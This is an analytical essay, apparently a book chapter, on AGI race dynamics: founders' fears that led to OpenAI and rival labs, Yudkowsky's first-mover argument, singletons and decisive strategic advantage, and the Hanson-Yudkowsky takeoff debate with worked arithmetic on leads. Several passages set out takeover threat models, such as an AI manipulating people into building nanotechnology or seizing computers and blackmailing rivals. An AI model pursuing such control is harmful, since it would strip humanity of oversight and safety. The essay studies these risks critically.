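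Fundraising also encouraged early completion dates. Near the end of his talk, Goertzel estimated that with "a bit more funding" his team was about a year from a fully functional artificial infant, a program that would learn like a baby in a simulated world. He put the remaining work at seven to ten person-years. His three full-time people would have needed 2.3 to 3.3 years to do it, so the one-year schedule assumed a team two or three times as large.

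Ben Goertzel's longer forecasts were also conditional. He thought powerful AGI was quite possible by 2020 if funders made a concerted effort, and that Novamente might build it in five years if it had enough money and everything went right. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he had called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and three years later he said he had seven years left, though the original ten had assumed that people really tried. Because the money never came, the forecasts were never properly tested, and they are better evidence of what he was asking for than of how near AGI was.

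### Grants, publication and defence

University researchers depended on grants and publications, which mostly rewarded narrow work because it gave results sooner. Voss described the effect in what he admitted was a caricature. Of all the people in AI, he wrote, 80% did not believe in general intelligence. Of those who did, 80% thought that human-level AI was impossible or very distant. Of the rest, 80% worked on narrow projects for commercial or academic-political reasons, and 80% of those left had a poor theory. Starting from 10,000 researchers, this leaves

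10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 16

Voss's percentages are invented, and he counted himself among the few people left after applying them. But Goertzel also thought there were few such people. He estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at a mainstream AI conference, or 2.5%, were now willing to discuss human-level intelligence, and he regarded even this as progress. He had also noticed at the 2006 workshop in Bethesda that many academics were more interested in general and superhuman AI than they usually admitted to their colleagues.

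University researchers had to publish, which made their work more open than company work, and they needed frequent results, which kept it narrow. Neither pressure gave them much reason to hurry towards AGI. They also had little reason to plan for its dangers, because someone modelling one part of memory did not expect to build a whole mind.

Defence agencies funded work at both universities and firms, but they did not fund a race to AGI. DARPA ran its BICA programme mainly for specific applications. Defence contracts kept Novamente in business and took up its staff's time. Defence money could also bring secrecy, because intelligence agencies do not usually want their tools described in public.

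### Ambition, cures and the fear of a careless rival

Builders in every kind of institution also wanted to solve the problem for its own sake. Goertzel thought that a system able to reflect on itself was "the most interesting thing in the long run", and he disliked the phrase "human-level AI" because it set the goal too low. Despite this ambition, he planned to take Novamente through stages of development modelled on a child's, and wanted to be sure it had mastered each one before moving on. He chose this approach for engineering reasons, but the slow progress would also give people time to notice if something was going wrong.

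The hope of cures and wealth gave builders a stronger reason to hurry. Anyone who expected AGI to end ageing also had a personal reason, since they had to live long enough to benefit. The title of Goertzel's talk referred to living on as software, and he expected AGI to give people a way to experiment with immortality. He guessed that AGI by copying the brain would take until about 2040, when he would be "a disturbingly old man".

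The public argument for speed was that AGI would save lives. Roughly 55 million people died each year in the mid-2000s, so if AGI would quickly prevent most deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. But the same arithmetic can support waiting. With about six billion people alive, a year of extra safety work that lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average. The case for speed therefore depended on whether another year of work would lower that chance by less than about one point, which nobody knew.

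Pre-emption is the wish to succeed before someone less careful does. The Singularity Institute stated it most clearly in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which described success as finishing a Friendly AI "before anyone else throws something together that only does recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky thought waiting was dangerous because the skill needed to cause a disaster would fall each year as computers got faster, while the skill needed to succeed safely would stay the same.

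Yudkowsky argues for both speed and caution, which conflict because safety takes extra work. A builder who accepts the argument may skip that work to save time, turning the project into another of the careless ones it was meant to beat. Yudkowsky saw this and treated the safety problems as part of the task. But builders also have to judge which projects are careless, and they tend to judge their own leniently.

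### The exciting announcement

Goertzel expected the field's lack of funding to end suddenly. In his 2007 talk he predicted a renaissance of AGI research within "5 to 15 years", that is, between 2012 and 2022. He thought that once someone announced a single "reasonably moderate level breakthrough", people would "jump all over it" and the field would grow very quickly.

In 2007, Goertzel was pleased to find 50 people willing to talk about artificial general intelligence. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and by early 2016 companies were competing hard for a small number of researchers. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, emailed Elon Musk, who was helping to fund the new laboratory, that Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million.

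The rest of the prediction fits less well. No single result started the change. In January 2018, Brockman listed about a dozen results that researchers admired, including AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognising images, and DeepMind's game-playing systems. None was a breakthrough in AGI as Goertzel meant it, and the people they attracted went into neural networks, which the builders of 2006 had mostly neglected. The closest match to one exciting announcement is OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, at the end of his period. It drew enormous attention and investment, but the field was already growing quickly.

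The number of groups openly aiming at AGI barely changed between 2017 and 2020, while spending rose steeply at the largest laboratories. A count that included every deep-learning group would probably have grown much faster. Goertzel was right that success would attract many newcomers, but most of the money went to a few large developers, and the small projects he knew gained little from it.

### From the circle of 2006 to DeepMind

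Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg is the most direct link to the earlier builders. He and Voss wrote the part of Voss's 2002 paper that compares a2i2 with Novamente, Cyc and other projects, and they concluded that researchers had "largely" abandoned AGI rather than tried it and failed. Legg later took his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI.

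A neglected field can attract newcomers because they have a chance of being first, even if they have no rival to fear. In 2010 the known AGI projects were small, and none had an obvious lead that DeepMind's founders needed to overtake. DeepMind's founding is therefore weak evidence for the idea that fear of existing developers creates new ones. DeepMind became important to that idea later, when other people began to fear it.

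### OpenAI and the fear of Google

For OpenAI, the evidence of fear is much stronger. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages between the founders released through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's own blog posts. Both sides had reasons to choose messages that helped their case, but the founders wrote them at the time, before the lawsuit.

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he defined the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to give individuals more power, with safety as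 "a first-class requirement".

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), pretrial evidence showed that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly and safely than the profit-driven companies run by the heads of Google and Facebook. This is Yudkowsky's pre-emption argument with named rivals, and it was available to people with far more money than the Singularity Institute had.

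Musk later gave a more personal account in testimony reported in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He said that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, and that OpenAI existed because of this remark. The testimony is consistent with the emails about whom he feared, but it deserves less weight because he was testifying as the plaintiff and the story presents him as the defender of humanity.

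OpenAI's launch changed DeepMind's behaviour almost at once. On the day of the announcement in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers.

Musk also wanted the group to look serious beside its competitors. The others had planned to raise $100 million, but he thought this would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google or Facebook spent. He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors while it was a non-profit (Fortune, 2024).

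In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He thought it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and wanted OpenAI to work with great urgency and produce a significant result within six to nine months. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

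Overestimating competitors is sensible for a company that only risks losing sales. It is harmful when the product may be dangerous, because every group that overestimates the others will hurry more than necessary. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, understood the technology better than Musk and was less alarmed about how close it was, but Musk had the money. Sutskever told him that several hard problems remained, that researchers still lacked key ideas, and that OpenAI was "doing pretty badly with language".

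### How the need to compete changed OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had planned to be open and to remain a non-profit, but both plans came under pressure. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that publishing everything would not solve the safety problem and might "increase the risk to the world". The message linked to an essay on whether AI should be open.

Sutskever's reply shows that the ideas of the 2006 circle had reached OpenAI. He explained that the essay's concern was a hard take-off in which safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, open publication would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI, which was competing for staff, should share everything for the time being because this helped recruitment, but should share less as AI came closer. Musk agreed in one word.

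The cost of computing then put OpenAI's non-profit structure in doubt. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that the smallest computer cluster with which a laboratory could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before, because researchers had learned to run one experiment on hundreds of chips at once. A month later he asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which he estimated would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He also wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year to be in the business of building safe AGI. If he was right, a laboratory founded for safety had to keep up with its competitors to pursue that goal.

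By January 2018 Musk thought that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founding member who by then led AI work at Musk's car company Tesla, estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing. OpenAI's reported donations from all its non-profit years total about $135 million, just over half that amount. Karpathy favored attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would have suited his employer, but DeepMind did operate on a larger scale than OpenAI.

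OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. At the 2026 trial, Altman defended the change as the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

### A second fear, and two more laboratories

The founders also feared that one of their own might control AGI. During talks about a for-profit company in September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis might create one, but said the structure under discussion would let Musk become a dictator himself if he chose to. Musk ended the talks the same day and left OpenAI in February 2018.

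In 2023 Musk founded a competitor, xAI. It was a for-profit company, while his suit sought to return OpenAI to a non-profit structure (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026). The contradiction came up at the trial. Musk argued that AI would end up "killing us all" unless profit-seekers had no part in it (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). He later acknowledged that xAI was for-profit.

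OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had sued to help xAI. In May 2026 the jury found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The verdict was about the filing deadline, so it did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed their mission or whether Musk's fear of them was sincere.

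Anthropic came more directly from OpenAI. Seven of OpenAI's leaders left and founded it in 2021, according to KTVU's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*. Their departure alone does not prove that they feared what OpenAI would build. But Anthropic has presented itself from the start as an AI safety company, and it defends building advanced models by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-minded developers should be among the leaders. Altman had made a similar argument to Musk six years earlier, but by 2021 OpenAI was itself one of the existing developers.

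These histories suggest a process that can sustain itself. One developer makes progress, and outsiders come to distrust it. They doubt that they can stop it, so they start a more careful competitor. The competitor needs top researchers, money and visible results, which makes it hurry and gives others a reason to distrust it in turn. The emails document most of these steps for OpenAI. xAI fits as well, though Musk also had commercial and personal reasons. The evidence of distrust is thinner for Anthropic, and the process seems to have started with DeepMind.

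### Do careful newcomers help?

OpenAI's founders argued that AI was coming anyway, but they also considered how to limit the danger. Their November 2015 plan required the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might threaten the safety of humanity. In a draft answer for a journalist, which he gave Musk in March 2016, Brockman argued that many AI agents of similar ability could keep a single bad actor in check. He added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers.

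In 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI could also advise governments that mistrusted other companies, keep other developers "honest and open" by its example, and put more effort into safety. He added that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. These serious commitments show that at least one founder understood the danger of racing. But he was too optimistic about the technical work. He thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years, which neither OpenAI nor anyone else did.

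The usual objection to new projects is that each one adds a competitor and brings the dangerous moment closer. Altman's starting point does not answer this objection, because even if nobody can prevent AGI, people can still affect when it arrives, and a new laboratory with excellent researchers is likely to make it arrive sooner.

Karpathy warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google and kept publishing its research, it might be "making things worse" by giving Google advances it could easily copy and use on a larger scale. In July 2017, Sutskever had already reported that technical papers from Google's DeepMind acknowledged direct use of an OpenAI algorithm. He presented this as a success, and by ordinary scientific standards it was, but it also meant that the founders had helped DeepMind after starting OpenAI because they were afraid of it.

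A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to disagree about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an existing developer would cause a disaster with probability 0.30 if left alone, and that a more careful newcomer would cause one with probability 0.15 if it came first. Let *q* be the newcomer's chance of coming first, and let *r* be the existing developer's risk once it has a rival to worry about. Entering the race reduces the total risk only if

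0.15*q* + (1 − *q*)*r* < 0.30

If *q* is 0.4, entry helps as long as *r* stays below 0.40, so the newcomer can make its rival much more careless and still do some good. If *q* is only 0.05, entry stops helping once *r* rises above about 0.308, an increase of less than one percentage point. A newcomer with little chance of winning therefore needs to be very confident that it will not make the leader hurry.

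This is a problem for Musk's defence of OpenAI, because in February 2018 he thought it was unlikely to become a counterweight to Google, even with Tesla's help. On that view, most of OpenAI's benefit had to come from its influence on other developers, through its example, its research or its advice to governments. If that influence lowered *r*, a laboratory could do good without winning.

There is some evidence of such influence, but it is hard to interpret. Brockman believed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body to promote responsible AI, to "steal OpenAI's thunder". If he was right, competition had led a rival to set up a forum for cooperation. But Brockman was not a neutral judge of Hassabis's motives, and the forum's existence does not show that its members took more care.

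To settle the argument, one would need to know how quickly and carefully Google would have worked if OpenAI had never existed, and how OpenAI would have worked without Anthropic. The newcomers' later success shows that they had a better chance of leading than Musk gave OpenAI in 2018, which strengthens the case for entry. That better chance probably also gave the older developers more reason to hurry.

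The founders' confidence in their own carefulness is not very reassuring. Musk told OpenAI's first staff that they had right on their side, but within two years his colleagues feared that he might become a dictator. In June 2015, Altman was working on a public letter about regulation that would apply to everyone, but he proposed holding it back until the new laboratory was under way.

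## Why the first project to take off might decide the outcome

A builder who hurries to beat a careless rival must believe that coming second would be too late. With most technologies, a later entrant can still succeed. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707, but Boeing sold far more aircraft. Yudkowsky thought AGI would be different because of what he called the first-mover effect.

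### Two assumptions and three thresholds

In his draft chapter of August 2006, Yudkowsky defined the first-mover effect as the case in which the outcome for intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold of intelligence. He listed two necessary assumptions:

1. The first AI to cross the threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly.
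2. The first AI to cross the same threshold, if it is Friendly, can stop a hostile AI from appearing or from harming people, or can find some other way to keep intelligent life safe and flourishing.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on assuming both that an unFriendly AI could wipe people out and that a Friendly AI could prevent this. If no Friendly AI could prevent it, a safe first AI would not end the danger, because other projects would go on building more AIs. Yudkowsky compared this case to dealing cards from a pack until the ace of clubs turns up. If the first AI could not do catastrophic damage on its own, researchers could learn from its failures, as engineers usually do. If both assumptions hold, someone has to get Friendly AI right only once, but on the first try and before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard.

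Yudkowsky gave three examples of what the threshold could be. In the first, it is the point at which each self-improvement enables the next. The leading AI goes from there to superintelligence in weeks or less, and projects are so few and far apart that no other AI reaches the threshold before the leader can overcome all opposition.

In his second example, the threshold is "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world at large scale and machine speed. One AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival and invents nanotechnology six hours before it. The six-hour lead is enough for the first AI to use its new machines to shut down the rival's research before it is finished.

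The third threshold is absorbing a resource that only one AI can have. The first AI to take over the Internet's computers might keep every other AI off them. It could then stop competing projects through economic domination, covert action, blackmail or manipulation. This example is the most dated, because developers now train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips joined by very fast links, and hijacked home computers would be a poor substitute.

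*Book review* (2008), which reviews the published book, calls some of the chapter's claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible. The reviewer still thought the argument needed only an important first-mover advantage, which depends only weakly on how fast AI improves. That is right for the third threshold, since a project with sole control of something essential could keep others out without improving quickly, but it is wrong for the other two. If self-improvement takes ten years, a rival that starts four months later will stay very close behind the leader throughout, and the leader will never have a period of overwhelming strength in which to stop it.

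Yudkowsky used the human species as a historical example. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, yet humans ended up with all the technology because they got there slightly earlier. This shows that a small difference in minds can have enormous results. But rival AI projects can read the leader's research, hire away its experts or steal a working copy of its AI, and chimpanzees had no comparable way to catch up with humans.

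### What the first AI would have to be able to do

The assumption that one AI could wipe out humanity depends on how powerful a superintelligent machine would be. Yudkowsky sorted people's guesses about this by the comparison they relied on. Some compare AI with human geniuses, and expect it to file patents, write brilliant papers or lead political movements. If they are right, a hostile AI would not be much more dangerous than a hostile genius, and the assumption fails. Others compare civilisations centuries apart, and expect AI to quickly build things that people assume are hundreds of years away. Yudkowsky thought the difference between species was the closest comparison. A wolf can't understand how a gun works, or what gives people the power to invent one. He admitted that this comparison doesn't help predict what such a machine would do.

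He also argued from physics that a machine could in principle run a mind like ours a million times faster, so that a year of thought would take 31 seconds. Signals in the brain travel at no more than about 150 metres a second, and each operation at a junction between nerve cells uses over a million times the theoretical minimum of energy.

A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would still need a way to act on the physical world, so Yudkowsky sketched how it might get one. It learns to predict how proteins fold, and designs DNA that codes for useful ones. It emails the designs to commercial laboratories, some of which already promised delivery within 72 hours. It pays, threatens or tricks someone into mixing the contents of the vials. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker, and builds a better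 machine. The whole process takes about a week, or more than 19,000 years of thinking time at that speed. Yudkowsky presented this as something he had imagined, and expected a faster mind to find a better way.

Part of the first step has since happened. In November 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. No molecular factories followed, but this doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold is a narrow program that can't plan, and predicting a natural protein's shape is easier than designing a machine out of new proteins. Still, the later steps plainly needed much more than the first one, including physical experiments that take time.

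DeepMind's lead didn't last either. It ended in less than eight months, in July 2021, when David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. The group had worked from DeepMind's public outline of its method, and DeepMind released its own code at the same time.

### Singletons and decisive advantages

The first project to take off might create what the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a word borrowed from mathematics, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.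 The term describes only a structure of power, so life under a singleton could be good or bad.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added the term "decisive strategic advantage", a level of superiority that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. A project with this advantage could use it to form a singleton, but might not. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. That may or may not have been a decisive advantage, but the United States did not use the bombs to set up a world government, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies, built its own bomb. An AI project with a similar lead might also hold back, or its leaders might disagree about what to do until the lead was gone. An AI that pursues its goals single-mindedly would be less likely to hesitate.

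How large an advantage a project needs to dominate depends on its opponents. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. If everyone else also has strong AI, a leader needs more of it.

The two assumptions of 2006 require different amounts of power. A Friendly AI would need something close to a singleton's power to prevent threats in order to protect people from every later AI, but an unFriendly one could cause a catastrophe with less. It could kill people and destroy both civilisation and itself in a single attack without ever having dominated anything. A first mover could therefore be strong enough to destroy civilisation but too weak to protect it from later AIs, as in Yudkowsky's card-dealing case. He thought this combination unlikely, but gave little argument for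 that view beyond his expectation of sharp jumps in intelligence.

### How much a lead is worth

A lead is a length of time, and its value depends on how much changes in that time. Suppose that after the threshold a project's ability doubles every *d* months. A second project crosses the same threshold *L* months later and then follows the same curve. When the second project crosses, the leader has already doubled its ability *L*/*d* times, so it is ahead by a factor of

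2^(*L*/*d*)

A project with a four-month lead is ahead by a factor of 2 if the doubling time is four months. If the doubling time is two weeks, the lead allows 8.7 doublings and puts the project ahead by a factor of about 400.

| Time for ability to double | Lead of one month | Lead of four months | Lead of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 |
| Four months | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
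| One month | 2 | 16 | about 4,100 |
| Two weeks | about 4.5 | about 400 | about 70 million |

"Ability" has no agreed unit, so these numbers are best read as amounts of useful research done per month. A leader with twice the research output of each rival is like a large company among medium-sized ones. Three such rivals working together would do one and a half times as much as the leader, if their outputs simply add up. If the leader instead had 400 times the output of each rival, no plausible alliance could match it.

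By the same formula, the shorter a project's lead, the faster its take-off must be for coming first to matter. A hundredfold advantage takes about 6.6 doublings, so a project with a four-month lead would have to double its ability every 18 days. With a three-week lead, it would have to double its ability about every three days.

Steady doubling is only one possibility. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover three outcomes: the intelligence of successive systems may explode, progress may merely speed up by some multiple, or the gains may quickly fizzle out. These outcomes would affect the leading project's advantage very differently.

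In an intelligence explosion, each improvement comes sooner than the last. If successive rewrites take 10, 5, 2.5 days and so on, the whole series takes 20 days. A rival three weeks behind would start after the leader had finished, while a rival ten days behind would start when the leader had finished only one rewrite. If AI speeds up progress by a constant factor instead, the same lead in time gives a proportionally larger advantage. For example, if ability used to double every year and AI triples the pace, a four-month lead now gives the same advantage as a full year did before. The leader is 2 times as capable as the rival, rather than 1.26 times. If the gains fizzle out, the leader makes one jump and the rival catches up by making the same jump four months later.

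Even an intelligence explosion must stop somewhere, because of physical limits or a shortage of chips and power. The second project will reach the same ceiling *L* months after the first unless something prevents it. A leader with a four-month lead therefore has about four months to turn a temporary advantage into lasting control. Its rivals could stop it without catching up. A government that saw a take-off coming could break into the project's computers or bomb its data centres, and would do best to act early, while the leader's advantage was still small.

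### How copying and trade shrink a lead

The formula assumes that the second project learns nothing from the first, which has rarely been true of any technology. Suppose that the leader doubles its ability every two weeks and starts 8.7 doublings ahead, and that each month the follower manages to copy a fifth of whatever separates them. After six months the gap is

8.7 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 2.3 doublings

which is a factor of about 5, down from 400. But the leader would have doubled another 13 times during those six months, and could have acted at any point. Copying protects the rest of the world only if it is fast compared with the take-off.

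Theft can shrink the lead much more abruptly. If a rival steals a two-week-old copy of the leader's program and has enough chips to run it, the lead drops to two weeks, however long it was before. In the example, the factor falls from 400 to 2 in a day.

Trade is a slower way for the leading project to gain power, because selling access to its AI lets competitors use it in their own research and gives everyone else a better tool for defence. If the leader stopped selling access, it would lose the income that pays for its chips, and its customers would wonder why it had stopped.

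Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might pull decisively ahead even if growth is continuous and involves many projects. He imagined AI speeding up technological growth by 10 to 100 times, and thought a lead of three years at 10 times the old pace, or 0.3 years at 100 times, could be enough. Either lead is equivalent to thirty years at the old pace, and he believed gaps of that size had given states a decisive advantage in the past.

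His argument holds only if information does not also start leaking ten or more times faster, and it is hard to guess whether it would. Spies and departing employees would not work faster just because research did, but AI systems that broke into computers or worked out how a competitor's product was made might.

Kokotajlo described an opposing view that takes the Industrial Revolution as its model. Growth was continuous, and countries shared it by trading and by stealing technology. Power became concentrated in a few nations at the technological frontier, but there were always several, and they kept one another in check. People who hold this view expect other AI projects to be only slightly weaker than the leader and to form coalitions against it.

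Kokotajlo sometimes heard the objection that, to stay ahead, a project would need more innovative power than the rest of the world combined. He thought that a superintelligence would have it. A less capable leader could keep its advantage partly by keeping its discoveries secret. If it makes 10 of every 100 useful discoveries and everyone else publishes the other 90, it can use all 100 while its rivals can use only 90. This advantage is small and lasts only as long as the others keep publishing.

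### Hanson against a local take-off

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought Yudkowsky was wrong about where progress comes from. The two argued about it in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published their posts as a book.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which wants money from investors. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another. Better design software, for instance, might help engineers make better chips, which then run still better design software. The company plans to keep its tools to itself, selling almost nothing, and use them to improve one another until it is strong enough to take over the world. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Economies are full of such loops, and most soon run out of easy gains.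 By his count, at most three in human history had been strong and lasting enough to change the world's growth rate substantially.

In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart led a team in California that built computer tools, including the mouse, partly to get better at building tools. The work was brilliant, but the team did not pull ahead of the rest of the world. Other people took its ideas and developed them elsewhere.

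Hanson then asked what makes the best of several competitors much better than the second best. A big gap is more likely if success depends on a few large insights rather than many small ones, and if each success makes the next one easier. It is less likely if information leaks and if competitors use common methods. He thought that information had come to leak more easily over time. Early humans left other species far behind, but latecomers to farming and industry fell behind by much less.

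Engineers also rarely design anything entirely new. They modify inherited designs and test the results, and their competitors have usually inherited the same designs.

Yudkowsky replied that none of the feedback loops in Hanson's examples improved the intelligence doing the improving. Engelbart's engineers got better tools, but their brains didn't change. An AI that improves its own design can put the whole gain into its next improvement, without waiting for the rest of the economy. He also doubted that AIs built on different principles could easily exchange what they had learned. If they couldn't do so easily, a follower would have less to copy and a leader would have less reason to trade. His precedents were the origin of life and the evolution of the human brain. The trends economists study all come from a period in which human brains hardly changed, so he thought they were a poor guide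 to what happens when minds improve.

Hanson granted that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact. He said he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-built AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

The gap between those numbers is smaller than one would expect from the tone of the debate. Someone who accepted Hanson's upper figure might still think a few people should spend their careers on the danger, and Hanson agreed that some people should work on it. The two could not settle whether a few large insights or many small ones separate an ordinary program from one that can improve itself without limit.

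In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself as a research problem, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He posed it as a set of open questions that he said had received little attention. This was more modest than his 2006 position, when he considered sharp jumps the most probable outcome, though even then he admitted he could not calculate this from any confirmed theory.

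Goertzel, who was still trying to build AGI, complained that he had read or skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", so he had to reconstruct one himself. In his version, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard take-off, which will then probably end badly for people. He found a real weakness in the argument, since uncertainty accumulates with each step. If each "probably" means 70%, the probability of both is 49%. That is still alarming, and someone who wants to dismiss the danger has to show that one of the steps is much less likely than 70%.

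### Who was right about the following years

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted deep learning well. Hanson admired Cyc and expected AI to need much accumulated knowledge like Cyc's. Instead, a fairly simple general method, applied to huge amounts of text, produced programs that can write essays, solve mathematical problems and write software. This fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on general intelligence better than Hanson's emphasis on many separate skills.

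Yudkowsky underestimated what the work would cost. In 2006 he did not expect Friendly AI researchers to need supercomputers, and he gave $100 million as an example of what a local effort might have to raise. Karpathy estimates that DeepMind spent $250 million in 2016 alone, excluding computing. Large projects depend on chip makers, power companies, investors and customers, so they are more like the economy Hanson described than like a few programmers with a brilliant idea.

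On leaks and copying, events have so far supported Hanson's view. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its language models on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and concealed most of that reasoning from users. A little over four months later, and less than seven weeks after the full version of o1 came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 in mathematics and programming in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1, so the method was no longer confined to two companies. OpenAI then said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would mean that selling access to a product had helped a competitor copy it.

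The same four-month lead appears in the table above. It was worth little in 2025 because nobody's ability was doubling every two weeks.

The leading company has also changed. In early 2018 Musk considered OpenAI certain to fail against Google, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than five years later. On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place in early September 2026, and by the end of the month Anthropic held it alone. The best downloadable Chinese model was then a fifth below the leader, by its maker's account. These differences are hard to translate into months, since a point on a combined index has no fixed meaning and the next point may take a week or half a year. But they don't suggest that any one company is far ahead of the others.

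### How far AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI made research much faster. The loop that Good and Yudkowsky described already exists in a limited sense. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a program in which Gemini models propose changes to code and test them, had made an important part of Gemini's own training software 23% faster. Total training time fell by only 1%, because that part was a small share of the whole.

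People who use AI tools can misjudge how much time they save. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so neither this result nor AlphaEvolve's 1% measures the present speed-up. The trial is still a good reason to want controlled measurements when a laboratory reports how much its own AI helps.

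The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. Suppose that writing code takes half of a research project's time and that waiting for experiments takes the other half. An AI that writes all the code instantly only doubles the speed. In general, if AI removes a share *s* of the total time, the work goes

1/(1 − *s*)

times as fast. Removing 90% of the time makes it ten times as fast.

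This suggests what a decisive four-month lead would require. If ability used to double once a year and improves in step with the speed of research, research would have to go 26 times as fast for ability to double every two weeks. AI would have to remove about 96% of the time the work now takes, including the time experiments run on chips. A laboratory could automate nearly all of its programming and still fall far short of that speed. It might reach it if AI also found ways to learn more from each experiment or to need fewer experiments, which the arithmetic doesn't rule out.

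### Why today's short leads do not settle the matter

The leading projects stayed close together during a period in which people did most of the research. Several of the things that kept them close might stop working in a take-off, so the record does not rule out one project getting far ahead.

Laboratories now catch up with one another by reading papers, hiring each other's staff, buying the same chips and testing each other's products. In a hard take-off, most new discoveries would come from programs inside one company. The company could choose not to publish those discoveries, and competitors couldn't hire the programs away. It might also stop releasing products. In 2016, Sutskever already planned for OpenAI to share less as it came closer to AGI. Employees could still leak information and hackers could still steal the program, but a rival would have only days or weeks to use what it obtained.

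Public rankings also compare only released models. A laboratory may have a better model that it is still testing or has decided not to release, and it would use that model for its research. In a take-off, the lead that matters is how far one laboratory's internal models are ahead of another's, and outsiders mostly can't see that.

Gradual progress can still lead to a sudden jump in effects. Each system may be only slightly better than one built a few months earlier, but if the older one cannot quite do research without human help and the newer one can, that small difference could determine which project starts to improve on its own. Critics reasonably reply that a nearly independent system would already speed up research a great deal for everyone who had one, so all the leading projects would approach the threshold together and faster. How far this holds depends on whether the remaining human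 help is a minor part of the research or holds up everything else.

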